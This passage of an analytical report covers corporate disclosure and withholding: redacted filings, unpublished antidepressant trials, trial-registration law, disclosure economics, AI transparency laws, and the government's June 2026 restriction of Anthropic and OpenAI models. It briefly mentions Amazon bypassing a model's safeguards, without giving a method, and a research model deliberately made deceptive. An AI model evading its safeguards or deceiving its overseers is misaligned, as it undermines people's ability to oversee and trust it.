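Companies selling shares for the first time face a similar choice about what to disclose. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), which describes research by Boone, Floros and Johnson, reports that companies that redact information seem to have more to lose if rivals learn it. But investors may suspect that the redactions hide bad terms, such as a poor price for an important product. Companies that redacted took an average of 13 days longer to go public. Withholding information for a truthful reason can therefore still hurt a company if investors can't check that reason.

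Their suspicion was partly right. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study that separated redactions by short interest, the amount of a company's stock that traders have borrowed and sold in the hope that its price will fall. When short interest was unusually high, redactions tended to come before poor profits, poor returns and a greater risk of a share-price crash. When it was low, good results tended to follow, as expected if the company was protecting a valuable secret. Heavy short selling can predict trouble with or without a redaction, so the study doesn't prove that the redacted text contained the bad news. It does show that strong and weak companies can give the same excuse, and that other evidence can help to tell them apart.

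Redaction also seems to benefit people inside the company. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that after companies filed redacted contracts, insiders traded more and share prices took longer to reflect new information than after unredacted ones. The researchers couldn't see the hidden text, so they had to judge its importance by its effects, a difficulty that SMU's *Redacted* (2023) describes. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC’s confidential treatment protocols?*, found that a widely used commercial database of loans also rarely includes the fees that companies redact.

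In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to apply before redacting information they judged immaterial, provided they met its other conditions. Thompson and colleagues found that companies then redacted more often and that insider trading after redactions became more pronounced, though prices absorbed news no more slowly than before. Some of the extra redactions may have protected real secrets that had not been worth an application before. But if that were the only change, insiders would have no obvious reason to trade more.

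A company that conceals a cyberattack has a similar excuse, since publicity could help other attackers before it has repaired its systems. If someone else then reveals the attack, investors learn both that it happened and that the company hid it. If the share price falls further than it does after attacks that companies announce themselves, investors could be punishing the concealment, but it could equally be that companies conceal their worst attacks. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare attacks that did similar damage. The same problem would arise if an outsider exposed an incident involving a lab's unreleased model.

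### When companies have to disclose

The research Shen described suggests that compulsory filings at least set a deadline for bad news. Rules about who hears the news first seem to matter less. In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped companies from giving important information to favoured investors before everyone else. University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* describes a study that found the rule had little effect on the release of bad news relative to good news. Around the same time, chief executives had also become more likely to publish next quarter's forecast with last quarter's results, which made the rule's effect harder to isolate. Generous severance pay did more to reduce delays, because executives who worried less about being fired were more open about failures.

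It is harder to say whether compulsory disclosure makes investors better off. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting requirements for exchange-listed companies to many larger companies whose shares traded over the counter. A natural test is whether shares in the newly covered companies did better than shares in similar companies that already had to report.

Even a clear gain would be open to several interpretations. Investors may have expected the law long before it passed, so the result could depend on when the researcher starts measuring. Other news may have favoured the companies that traded over the counter. The gain might also be a transfer from insiders to outside shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, but outside shareholders expect insiders to take $5 million from them through secret dealings. Those shareholders will pay as if the whole company were worth $95 million.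 If disclosure stops the dealings, the value of the shares rises by $5 million, but the company produces no more than before. Share prices also leave out benefits and costs to people who own no shares, including customers, rivals and the taxpayers who fund the regulator.

### What share prices can't show about AI

A company's share price reflects many people's judgments, including those of professional sceptics. A trader who suspects that a silent company is hiding losses can bet against its shares and profit when the losses come out. Those bets lower the price, so even an investor who has never read a filing gets some protection from other people's scepticism. Cinema-goers don't get this protection, because a ticket to a terrible film costs as much as a ticket to a good one. A hospital choosing an AI system is closer to the cinema-goer. It has to judge for itself what a missing test result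 means, and other hospitals' scepticism doesn't make the system any cheaper or safer.

Some labs have traded shares, but a share price reflects the whole company, which is one reason the fall in Meta's shares was such poor evidence about Behemoth. Nobody can short a single unreleased model the way they can short a company.

Investors can also check their guesses regularly, because a silent company must still report its earnings. Those reports let Bertomeu and colleagues compare what silent companies earned with what analysts had expected. Critics review a film withheld from them before release within days of its opening. But a lab may never release a withheld model or let anyone else test it, so outsiders who guessed wrong might never find out.

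Silence is also easier to interpret in these studies than when it comes from an AI lab. Investors mostly have to judge how bad the undisclosed news is, and moviegoers don't have to consider whether a studio kept a film from critics because it was dangerous. People outside a lab have to decide whether a withheld model is weak, dangerous or neither, and being more sceptical about its quality won't help them tell a weak model from a dangerous one.

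Even perfectly informed investors might reward a release that endangers the public, because most of the harm from a model may fall on people with no stake in the lab. Suppose investors know that releasing a model would earn the lab $500 million and has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage to hospitals. The expected damage is $2 billion. If the lab would have to pay at most $1 billion, its expected loss is at most $100 million, so its shares should rise when it announces the release.

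## What compulsory reporting changed in drug trials

Drug companies could once choose which test results to publish, much as AI labs can now. A missing result could mean that a drug didn't work, that it harmed people, or that nobody had found time to write up the trial. Since 2007 American law has required companies and universities to publish the results of many trials, and researchers have compared disclosures from before and after the change.

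### The missing antidepressant trials

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The main evidence comes from trials in which some patients take the drug and others take a placebo. The company has to give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. For a long time, it could choose which of those results to publish in the medical journals that doctors read.

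*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used FDA reviews to find out what the journals had left out. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main measure. Companies published all but one of these, according to a later review, *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. A reanalysis of the same data, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, counts 23 trials whose results were never published. Of the trials that were published, 94% looked positive, as American Medical News (2008) reported.

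| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Not positive | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 48 successes and 3 failures, when the full record of trials was close to even. The drugs also looked more effective than they were. A drug's effect size is how much more patients improve on it than on a placebo, divided by the typical variation between patients. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third.

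### Why doctors couldn't allow for it

Of the 23 unpublished trials in the table, 22 had not clearly succeeded. A doctor who knew that a trial had taken place and that its results had never been published could have been about 96% sure that it wasn't a clear success.

Doctors had no list of trials to check the journals against. Like the investors in Dye's model, they couldn't tell whether a company was withholding bad results or had no results to report, because an unpublished trial, unlike a redacted contract, leaves no visible gap. The FDA's reviews contained the missing results, but a doctor would have had to know to look there and then match each trial to its article.

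Doctors also couldn't correct the problem by discounting every article equally, because the bias varied so much between drugs. No fluoxetine (Prozac) trials went unpublished, while 67% of the bupropion trials did. The FDA's data put fluoxetine's effect 10% below the published figure and nefazodone's 41% below. Even a doctor who knew the average and cut every published effect by a quarter would have underestimated fluoxetine's effect and overestimated nefazodone's, and might have prescribed the wrong one.

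The 11 unfavourable trials that companies published as successes were even harder to spot, because articles about them existed. A company could make such a trial look successful by emphasising a favourable secondary result or by analysing the data differently than planned.

### Registration and compulsory results

The obvious remedy is to make researchers announce a trial before they know its result. The United States launched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would require advance registration for publication. The registration rate rose 73% over five months in 2005. The requirement was a strong incentive because researchers had to register while they still hoped for a result worth publishing.

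Congress went further with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register many trials and report their results. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, shows how slowly the law took effect. Sponsors had to post results in the registry within a year of the last patient's final visit for the main measure. But people disagreed about which trials the law covered, and the government didn't settle the question until it issued a regulation that came into force in 2017. The regulation also let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. The first results under the new rules were due in January 2018.

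Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant study on four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive. Companies accurately published all 15 of these and 7 of the 15 unfavourable trials (47%), compared with 11% of unfavourable trials for the older drugs. The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

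All the remaining bias came from the two older drugs of the four. The makers of vilazodone published two successful trials and none of the five failures, so a doctor would have seen two successes in two trials rather than two in seven. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a single article, which pooled their data and handled patients who dropped out differently from the main analysis. The pooled result looked like a success. Turner and colleagues calculated that the original method would have given an effect of 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

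The 30 trials suggest that registration mattered. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of them, and companies published all 22 in some form, though they disguised the two desvenlafaxine failures. Companies never published six of the eight trials without a number, and all six had failed. The unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies hid more. But Dye's model would predict this pattern, since a company can't pretend a registered trial never happened.

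Turner and colleagues cite a study of heart and diabetes drugs that also found less publication bias after the 2007 law. That study covered only "pivotal" trials, a label that companies and regulators often attach after a trial has succeeded, so it may have missed many failures. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

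Trials of newer antidepressants were also larger, with a median of about 440 patients, three times as many as before. The FDA still judged only half of them positive, so a drop in failures doesn't explain why companies reported results more openly.

More honest reporting can put a company at a disadvantage while older, biased articles are still in use. In journal articles, the newer antidepressants had an average effect 0.12 lower than the older ones, but in the FDA's data the gap was only 0.07. Much of the newer drugs' apparent inferiority came from companies publishing more of their failed trials. An AI lab that publishes its full test results faces the same problem when customers compare it with a lab that publishes only its best benchmarks.

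### Compliance without fines

DeVito and colleagues examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new regulation by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, including 40.9% on time. The on-time share stopped improving in mid-2018.

Companies had the most to hide, but their odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few, probably because they had staff who knew the rules. This suggests that much of the information was missing because of neglect rather than concealment. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for openness in medical research, makes a similar argument about universities, where academics gain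 little for their careers by writing up a treatment that failed.

Some withholding also seems deliberate. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. A company that has a compliance department and still misses the deadline may have a reason. A missing result is therefore better evidence of bad news when the sponsor is a large drug company than when it is a small hospital that runs one trial a decade.

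Reporting seems to have improved since 2019, though researchers count the trials in different ways. In April the FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED cites a figure of 21.5% from an independent tracker. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study which found that half of medicine trials in Europe were violating a new transparency law.

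The FDA has hardly used its power to punish. As of July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed formal notices to eight parties and no fines. The earliest notice dated from April 2021, almost 14 years after Congress passed the law. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) confirmed that the agency had fined nobody in five years. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA refused a campaign group's petition for fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

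One obstacle to enforcement is the law's complexity. TranspariMED explains that the FDA has to search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the agency tried a simpler approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Lawyers told Al-Faruque that some sponsors don't know about the requirement or forget the deadline, and a reminder may be enough for them. It will do less to persuade a company that has decided to withhold a bad result. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

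The reporting law allows fines of $10,000 a day, but none have been collected. Even so, the public has results for at least 70% of the trials the law covers. Registration is probably much of the reason, because outsiders can now count the missing results and name the organisations responsible.

### Rejection letters and press releases

Companies also choose what to say when the FDA turns a drug down. The agency explains its reasons in a "complete response letter", which it long treated as confidential. In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies had disclosed 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14%, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of the matching press releases mentioned the request. The FDA cited higher death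 rates among patients who took the drug in seven letters, and only one company told the public.

The 14% figure may make companies look worse than they were. The letters gave an average of 11 reasons each, many of them presumably technical, and nobody expects a press release to list them all. The omitted deaths are much harder to excuse. Companies also announced good news far more often. Another FDA study found that they had announced 222 of 249 new drug applications (89%), according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*.

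Investors in these companies usually knew that the FDA had rejected the drug, but they couldn't tell from the rejection whether the problem was a factory inspection or a patient's death. If unraveling had worked, companies with minor problems would have published their letters to show the problems were minor. Few seem to have done so, perhaps because the letters also contained details that would help competitors.

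In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for applications from 2020 to 2024. But according to *FDA releases 200+ rejection letters to drugmakers* in Becker's Hospital Review, the batch covered only drugs the agency had later approved, and many of the letters were already public. That September the agency released 89 more letters and promised to publish new ones promptly.

The policy has been unstable since. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the president of an advocacy group, describes how the FDA paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The agency confirmed the pause in July and started posting letters again days later. On November 12 it seemed to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.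 But by December 2 it had posted two prominent letters from that same month. Staffing is an obstacle as well as trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA some years earlier, said he had dropped the idea of publishing the letters because the agency lacked the staff to black out confidential passages.

One of the November letters went to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug. Summit announced that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and added that no approved treatment for such patients had provided it. Hobbs (2026), in the drug industry column *Watchdog Wednesday*, took this as a hint that the agency had been unreasonable. He advised companies to write their announcements assuming that investors will soon read the letter itself. The advice shows what industry insiders now expect, but establishing whether press releases have become more candid would require repeating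 Lurie's comparison.

### When a disclosure rule discourages testing

All these rules apply only to information that exists. In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out that a company may respond to compulsory disclosure of information by choosing not to collect it.

Suppose a company sells a drug that has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous side effect, and a $5 million trial would show whether it does. The drug will earn $100 million if the trial shows it is safe, nothing if the trial shows it is harmful, and $50 million if doctors know that nobody has run the trial.

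First suppose that publishing results is optional and doctors can't tell whether a company has run a trial. If doctors gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company could run the trial in secret, earn $100 million half the time, and hide the bad result the other half and still earn $50 million. That averages $75 million, or $70 million after paying for the trial. Sceptical doctors know every company has this incentive, so they treat silence as a bad result and don't prescribe the drug. The company then has to run the trial to sell anything. It earns $45 million on average after paying for the trial, and doctors learn the result.

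Now suppose the law requires the company to publish the result of any trial it runs. If it publishes no result, doctors can conclude that it ran no trial, so an untested drug earns $50 million. The company would average only $45 million with a trial, so it doesn't run one.

| Rule | Company's average profit and choice if doctors are sceptical of silence | The same if doctors trust silent companies |
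|---|---|---|
| Publishing is optional | $45 million; runs the trial | $70 million; runs the trial |
| Company must publish any result | $50 million; no trial | $50 million; no trial |
| Company must run the trial and publish | $45 million; runs the trial | $45 million; runs the trial |

A duty to test solves the problem because the company can no longer choose to remain ignorant. The duty needs a penalty, but a modest one would be enough in this example because the company gains only $5 million by skipping the trial. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

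The trial is worth requiring only if the knowledge is worth more than it costs. Suppose a harmful drug would cause $40 million in injuries to patients, which the company doesn't pay for and the drug's sales don't reflect. An untested drug then does $20 million of damage on average, which a $5 million trial would prevent. Without those injuries, the trial would only move sales from unlucky companies to lucky ones. Steven Shavell's 1994 analysis depends on this difference between information that is useful in itself and information that only changes a price. When a test makes a product more valuable to its buyers, the seller can charge for the improvement. If the trial also showed doctors which patients could take the drug safely, and so raised average sales to $60 million, the company would earn $55 million after paying for the trial and would run it without being required to.

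In 2012 Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell compared optional and compulsory disclosure of product risks. Compulsory disclosure is better once a company has the information, but optional disclosure may be better overall because it encourages companies to investigate the risks. The right-hand column of the table gives an example. When doctors are trusting and publishing is optional, harmful drugs stay on sale, but doctors learn which of the other drugs are safe. Under compulsory disclosure without a duty to test, doctors learn nothing about any of the drugs. Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of rule makes no difference if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause.

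Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro applied the idea to clinical trials in 2009. In their model, compulsory registration is enough to reveal every result, even if publishing results remains optional, because doctors assume the worst about a registered trial with no results. The record of unpublished antidepressant trials suggests that this assumption would usually be right. But registration also discourages companies from running trials. As in the example, a company that registers a trial can no longer hide a bad result, so it would average $45 million by running the trial and would rather keep the $50 million.

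A duty to test also has to specify the test, because a company otherwise has a reason to choose a weak one. Suppose it can run a small trial that detects the side effect in only one harmful drug out of five. Of 100 drugs, 50 are safe and pass, and 40 of the 50 harmful ones also pass, so a drug that passes still has a 44% chance of being harmful. If doctors assume that any drug that passes is safe, the company earns $100 million on 90 of the 100 drugs.

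### Whether drug companies tested less

The antidepressant studies show no sign that companies ran fewer trials once they had to disclose them. The FDA's files held about six trials for each of the older drugs and between seven and eight for each of the newer ones, and the newer trials were larger. But this hardly tests the theory, because companies must run trials to get a new drug licensed. The studies also covered only drugs that won approval, so they can't show whether companies abandoned others without testing them.

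The theory applies better after approval, when the drug is on sale and a further trial can mainly bring bad news. The FDA can still order studies, but it has less leverage because the company already has its licence. Federal records show many of these studies overdue or behind schedule (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). A smaller study that RAPS described in 2026 was more encouraging and found that companies had finished 76 of 88 required safety and effectiveness trials by the end of 2023. They had published 94% of the finished effectiveness trials but only 75% of the finished safety trials.

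Late studies fit the theory but don't prove it, because a company might delay out of fear of the result or because it can't find patients willing to risk a placebo when they could get the drug from a doctor. The best evidence would come from trials that nobody requires, such as a comparison with a rival's drug. If companies ran fewer of these after 2007, disclosure might have deterred them. Studies of compliance can't show such a drop because they only cover registered trials, and companies don't register trials they have decided not to run.

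The drug evidence therefore supports requiring tests more than it supports the warning that disclosure discourages optional ones. Companies test extensively when a licence depends on it, but fall behind otherwise. It is unknown how many optional trials disclosure has discouraged.

### What drug regulators have that AI regulators lack

The FDA's first advantage is that it can make a company test a drug by withholding the licence to sell it. Federal vetting of frontier models is voluntary, so a lab that expects an awkward result can skip the test and release the model. A rule that only required labs to publish the tests they had run would make skipping tests more attractive.

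Drug regulators also have endpoints, the measures that decide whether a trial has succeeded. In an antidepressant trial, the endpoint is the change in patients' scores on a depression scale, and the company names it before the trial starts. This let Turner and colleagues see that the pooled desvenlafaxine article had changed the analysis. AI labs share few such measures, and they write their own definitions of a dangerous result. Some AI tests come close to a good endpoint, such as AISI's simulated network attacks, which a model either completes or doesn't.

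The FDA also knows about failed trials, because it receives the plan for a study before the study begins. A company can't later pretend that the trial never happened or that it was measuring something else. Nobody has a comparable view of an AI lab's tests. A drug trial with 440 patients is hard to conceal, whereas a lab can run a test overnight on its own computers, change the model slightly and run it again. Registering every informal test would be impractical. A regulator could register a short list of formal tests, but it would need access to the lab's records to know that staff hadn't already practiced them.

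Once a lab releases an AI model, outsiders can repeat many of the lab's tests in days and at little cost, whereas a second drug trial may take years. They can check capability scores and some safeguards this way, but not withheld models or the results of tests that need a version without safeguards.

Informing a regulator is also only a partial substitute for informing the public. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials and could consider them when deciding whether to approve the drugs. But doctors choosing among the approved drugs relied on journals in which almost every trial had succeeded.

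## What disclosure rules would change for AI labs

Outsiders have no list of the models AI labs have trained, just as doctors had no list of the drug trials companies had run before trial registration. California and the European Union already require labs to disclose some of what they know, and New York will from January 2027. Most of these duties begin when a lab releases a model, so outsiders learn least about the models it withholds.

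| Law | What triggers disclosure | Who receives it | What a lab may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Release; internal use; serious incidents | The public on release, a state office for the rest | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a registration duty for developers | The public on release, the state's financial regulator for the rest | The same |
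| EU AI Act | Training above a computing threshold | The European Commission, which publishes a list of models | Confidential business information, from the public list |
| EU code of practice | Putting a model on the market | The Commission's AI Office, with a summary for the public | Almost nothing from the full report; sensitive details from the summary |
| US securities law | Regular reports and share sales | Everyone | Facts that no rule requires, unless the gap makes a statement misleading |

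### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a "transparency report", which can be a system card, by the day it deploys such a model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

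A lab "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Project Glasswing would probably count as deployment, since the partners were using Mythos Preview to secure their own software. A lab may therefore have to publish a report on a restricted release that the public can't use, but not on a model that only its own staff use.

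A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised yearly figures on serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish anything about the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many unreleased models they describe.

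Labs may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, but nobody routinely checks the stated reason. An earlier draft of the law, as described by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not.

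SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The wording seems to cover exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a lab that described a failed model as too dangerous to release might break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). In an earlier example, a weak lab gained $1.5 billion by pretending that its model was dangerous. A $1 million fine would hardly deter that lab, though the scandal of being exposed might.

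The law also protects employees who report a danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These whistleblower provisions don't cover speaking to reporters, as the insiders in Mills's story did.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that repeat violations can cost $3 million. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law. An office in the state's financial regulator will receive the confidential summaries and can share them with other government bodies under the bill text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

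New York also adds a form of registration. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statute requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models, so the register won't show whether Anthropic has a Model 3. However, the office can demand further information and might be able to require a list of models without a new law.

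Another bill in the New York State Senate would make large developers hire an outside verifier each year to check whether their redactions met the legal conditions and to review their statements about catastrophic risk. This would help test developers' stated reasons for leaving information out.

### The European Union

The EU's notification rule comes closest to a register of models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The default threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The rule requires such early notice because developers plan training and allocate computing power well in advance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A lab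 may therefore have to notify the Commission before it knows whether the model is good, just as a drug company registers a trial before it knows the result.

It is unclear whether the rule reaches a model that a lab never sells. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act never explicitly mentions internal deployment. The argument for including it is that the Act covers AI systems that a provider "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. A recital also treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system.

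The main obstacle is an exemption for AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this narrowly by borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. On this reading, a lab could claim the exemption for a small model deliberately made deceptive in order to study deception, but not for a model that helps engineers build the next commercial release. This distinction seems sensible, but Pistillo presents it as one answer to an open question. An American lab that used a model only in California could also argue that this was not use "in the Union".

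The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives regulators much more detail once a model reaches the market. As reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it requires signatories to give the AI Office a full Model Report by then, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it has an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The Model Report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, so the office may get some warning of unreleased successors. Companies must publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

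### What a listed lab owes its investors

Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has also had duties to investors. One SEC rule, Item 303, requires listed companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties likely to affect their results. A new model that failed badly could be one.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company that had not discussed an approaching international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, even though its subsidiary stored fuel oil. The Court ruled that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits misleading statements, solely because a company failed to disclose something required by Item 303. They can sue if the omission turns something the company did say into a half-truth. JD Supra quotes the Court's description of half-truths as "representations that state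 the truth only so far as it goes". To illustrate the difference between silence and a half-truth, the opinion compares a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

If a listed lab's next flagship model fails and the lab never mentions it, investors will struggle to sue under Rule 10b-5(b). If the lab says the model is still in safety testing but leaves out that it is a disappointment, the lab may have told a half-truth. The SEC can still act against a company that breaks Item 303, as the law firm Kramer Levin notes in *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*. The Court also contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with the law on registration statements, the documents a company files before selling new shares. Leaving a required fact out of a registration statement can make the company liable even if nothing else in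 it is misleading. Anthropic's silence was therefore legally riskier in its listing documents than it is in a routine quarterly report.

These rules resemble Grossman's apple market, where the seller may be vague but may not lie. They make a listed lab's claims more believable. But they make complete silence safer than a partial explanation, so a cautious lawyer might advise a lab not to say why it is withholding a model.

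### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in when the government would look at a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models that nobody planned to sell. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets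 no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would send information mainly to the federal regulator. An evaluator inside a lab could see evidence that the lab would redact from a public report, but the public would still depend on what the regulator chose to publish.

### How the government withheld models in June 2026

The government had already blocked a model without any of these bills. President Trump's June 2 order set up voluntary vetting, after weeks of delay while the administration argued over how strict to make it. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

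Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon sent officials a report on how it had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing an unspecified national security threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The controls also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so they would have applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

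Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with the security expert Katie Moussouris, who thought the response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. She said Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending a system would normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

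In late June, before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Officials had been able to preview the model, and a source said they intervened because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Cybersecurity Dive stressed that the request was not binding. OpenAI said it complied because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. About 20 organisations got access to the most powerful version, according to Steptoe, and the list wasn't public.

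On June 26, the day that preview began, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, according to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to search its models for weaknesses, report misuse to the authorities and plan later releases with officials. The Commerce Department's AI lab had tested the new safety filter. Anthropic also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

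### What a government order reveals

An order that every lab would have to obey can't show which labs would have withheld their models voluntarily. Anthropic clearly preferred to keep Fable 5 available, since it had put the model on sale and, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, had resisted requests to withdraw it. OpenAI had some choice, but its compliance shows mainly that it wanted to avoid a fight with the government.

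The decision is better evidence of what officials believed. They had little reason to restrict a weak model. Of the 100 invented models in the first example, 30 are weak, 10 dangerous and 60 ordinary. Suppose the government restricts 60% of the dangerous models, 5% of the ordinary ones and none of the weak ones. That is six dangerous models and three ordinary ones, so a restricted model has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If officials also restrict models to put pressure on companies they dislike, raising the share of ordinary models restricted to 30%, the chance falls to 25% (6 in 24).

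The second possibility was a serious one in June. The Defense Department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Steptoe reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI makes a grudge less likely to be the whole explanation, because the government had a better relationship with OpenAI and still applied much the same standard. An official had already told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

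Even a sincere assessment may be wrong, or may be more about capability than danger. According to Steptoe, Zvi judged the top version of GPT-5.6 clearly better than GPT-5.5 but not as good as Mythos. It is also unclear why officials lifted the controls. They may have decided that the new filter was good enough, or they may have wanted Anthropic's cooperation and lifted the controls once they had it.

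Both companies wanted a formal process to replace these case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Such a process could make withholding easier to interpret if the government published which models it was reviewing. If the reviews were secret, a lab with a weak model could hint that it was waiting for permission, and outsiders could not check.

### Four rules on one example

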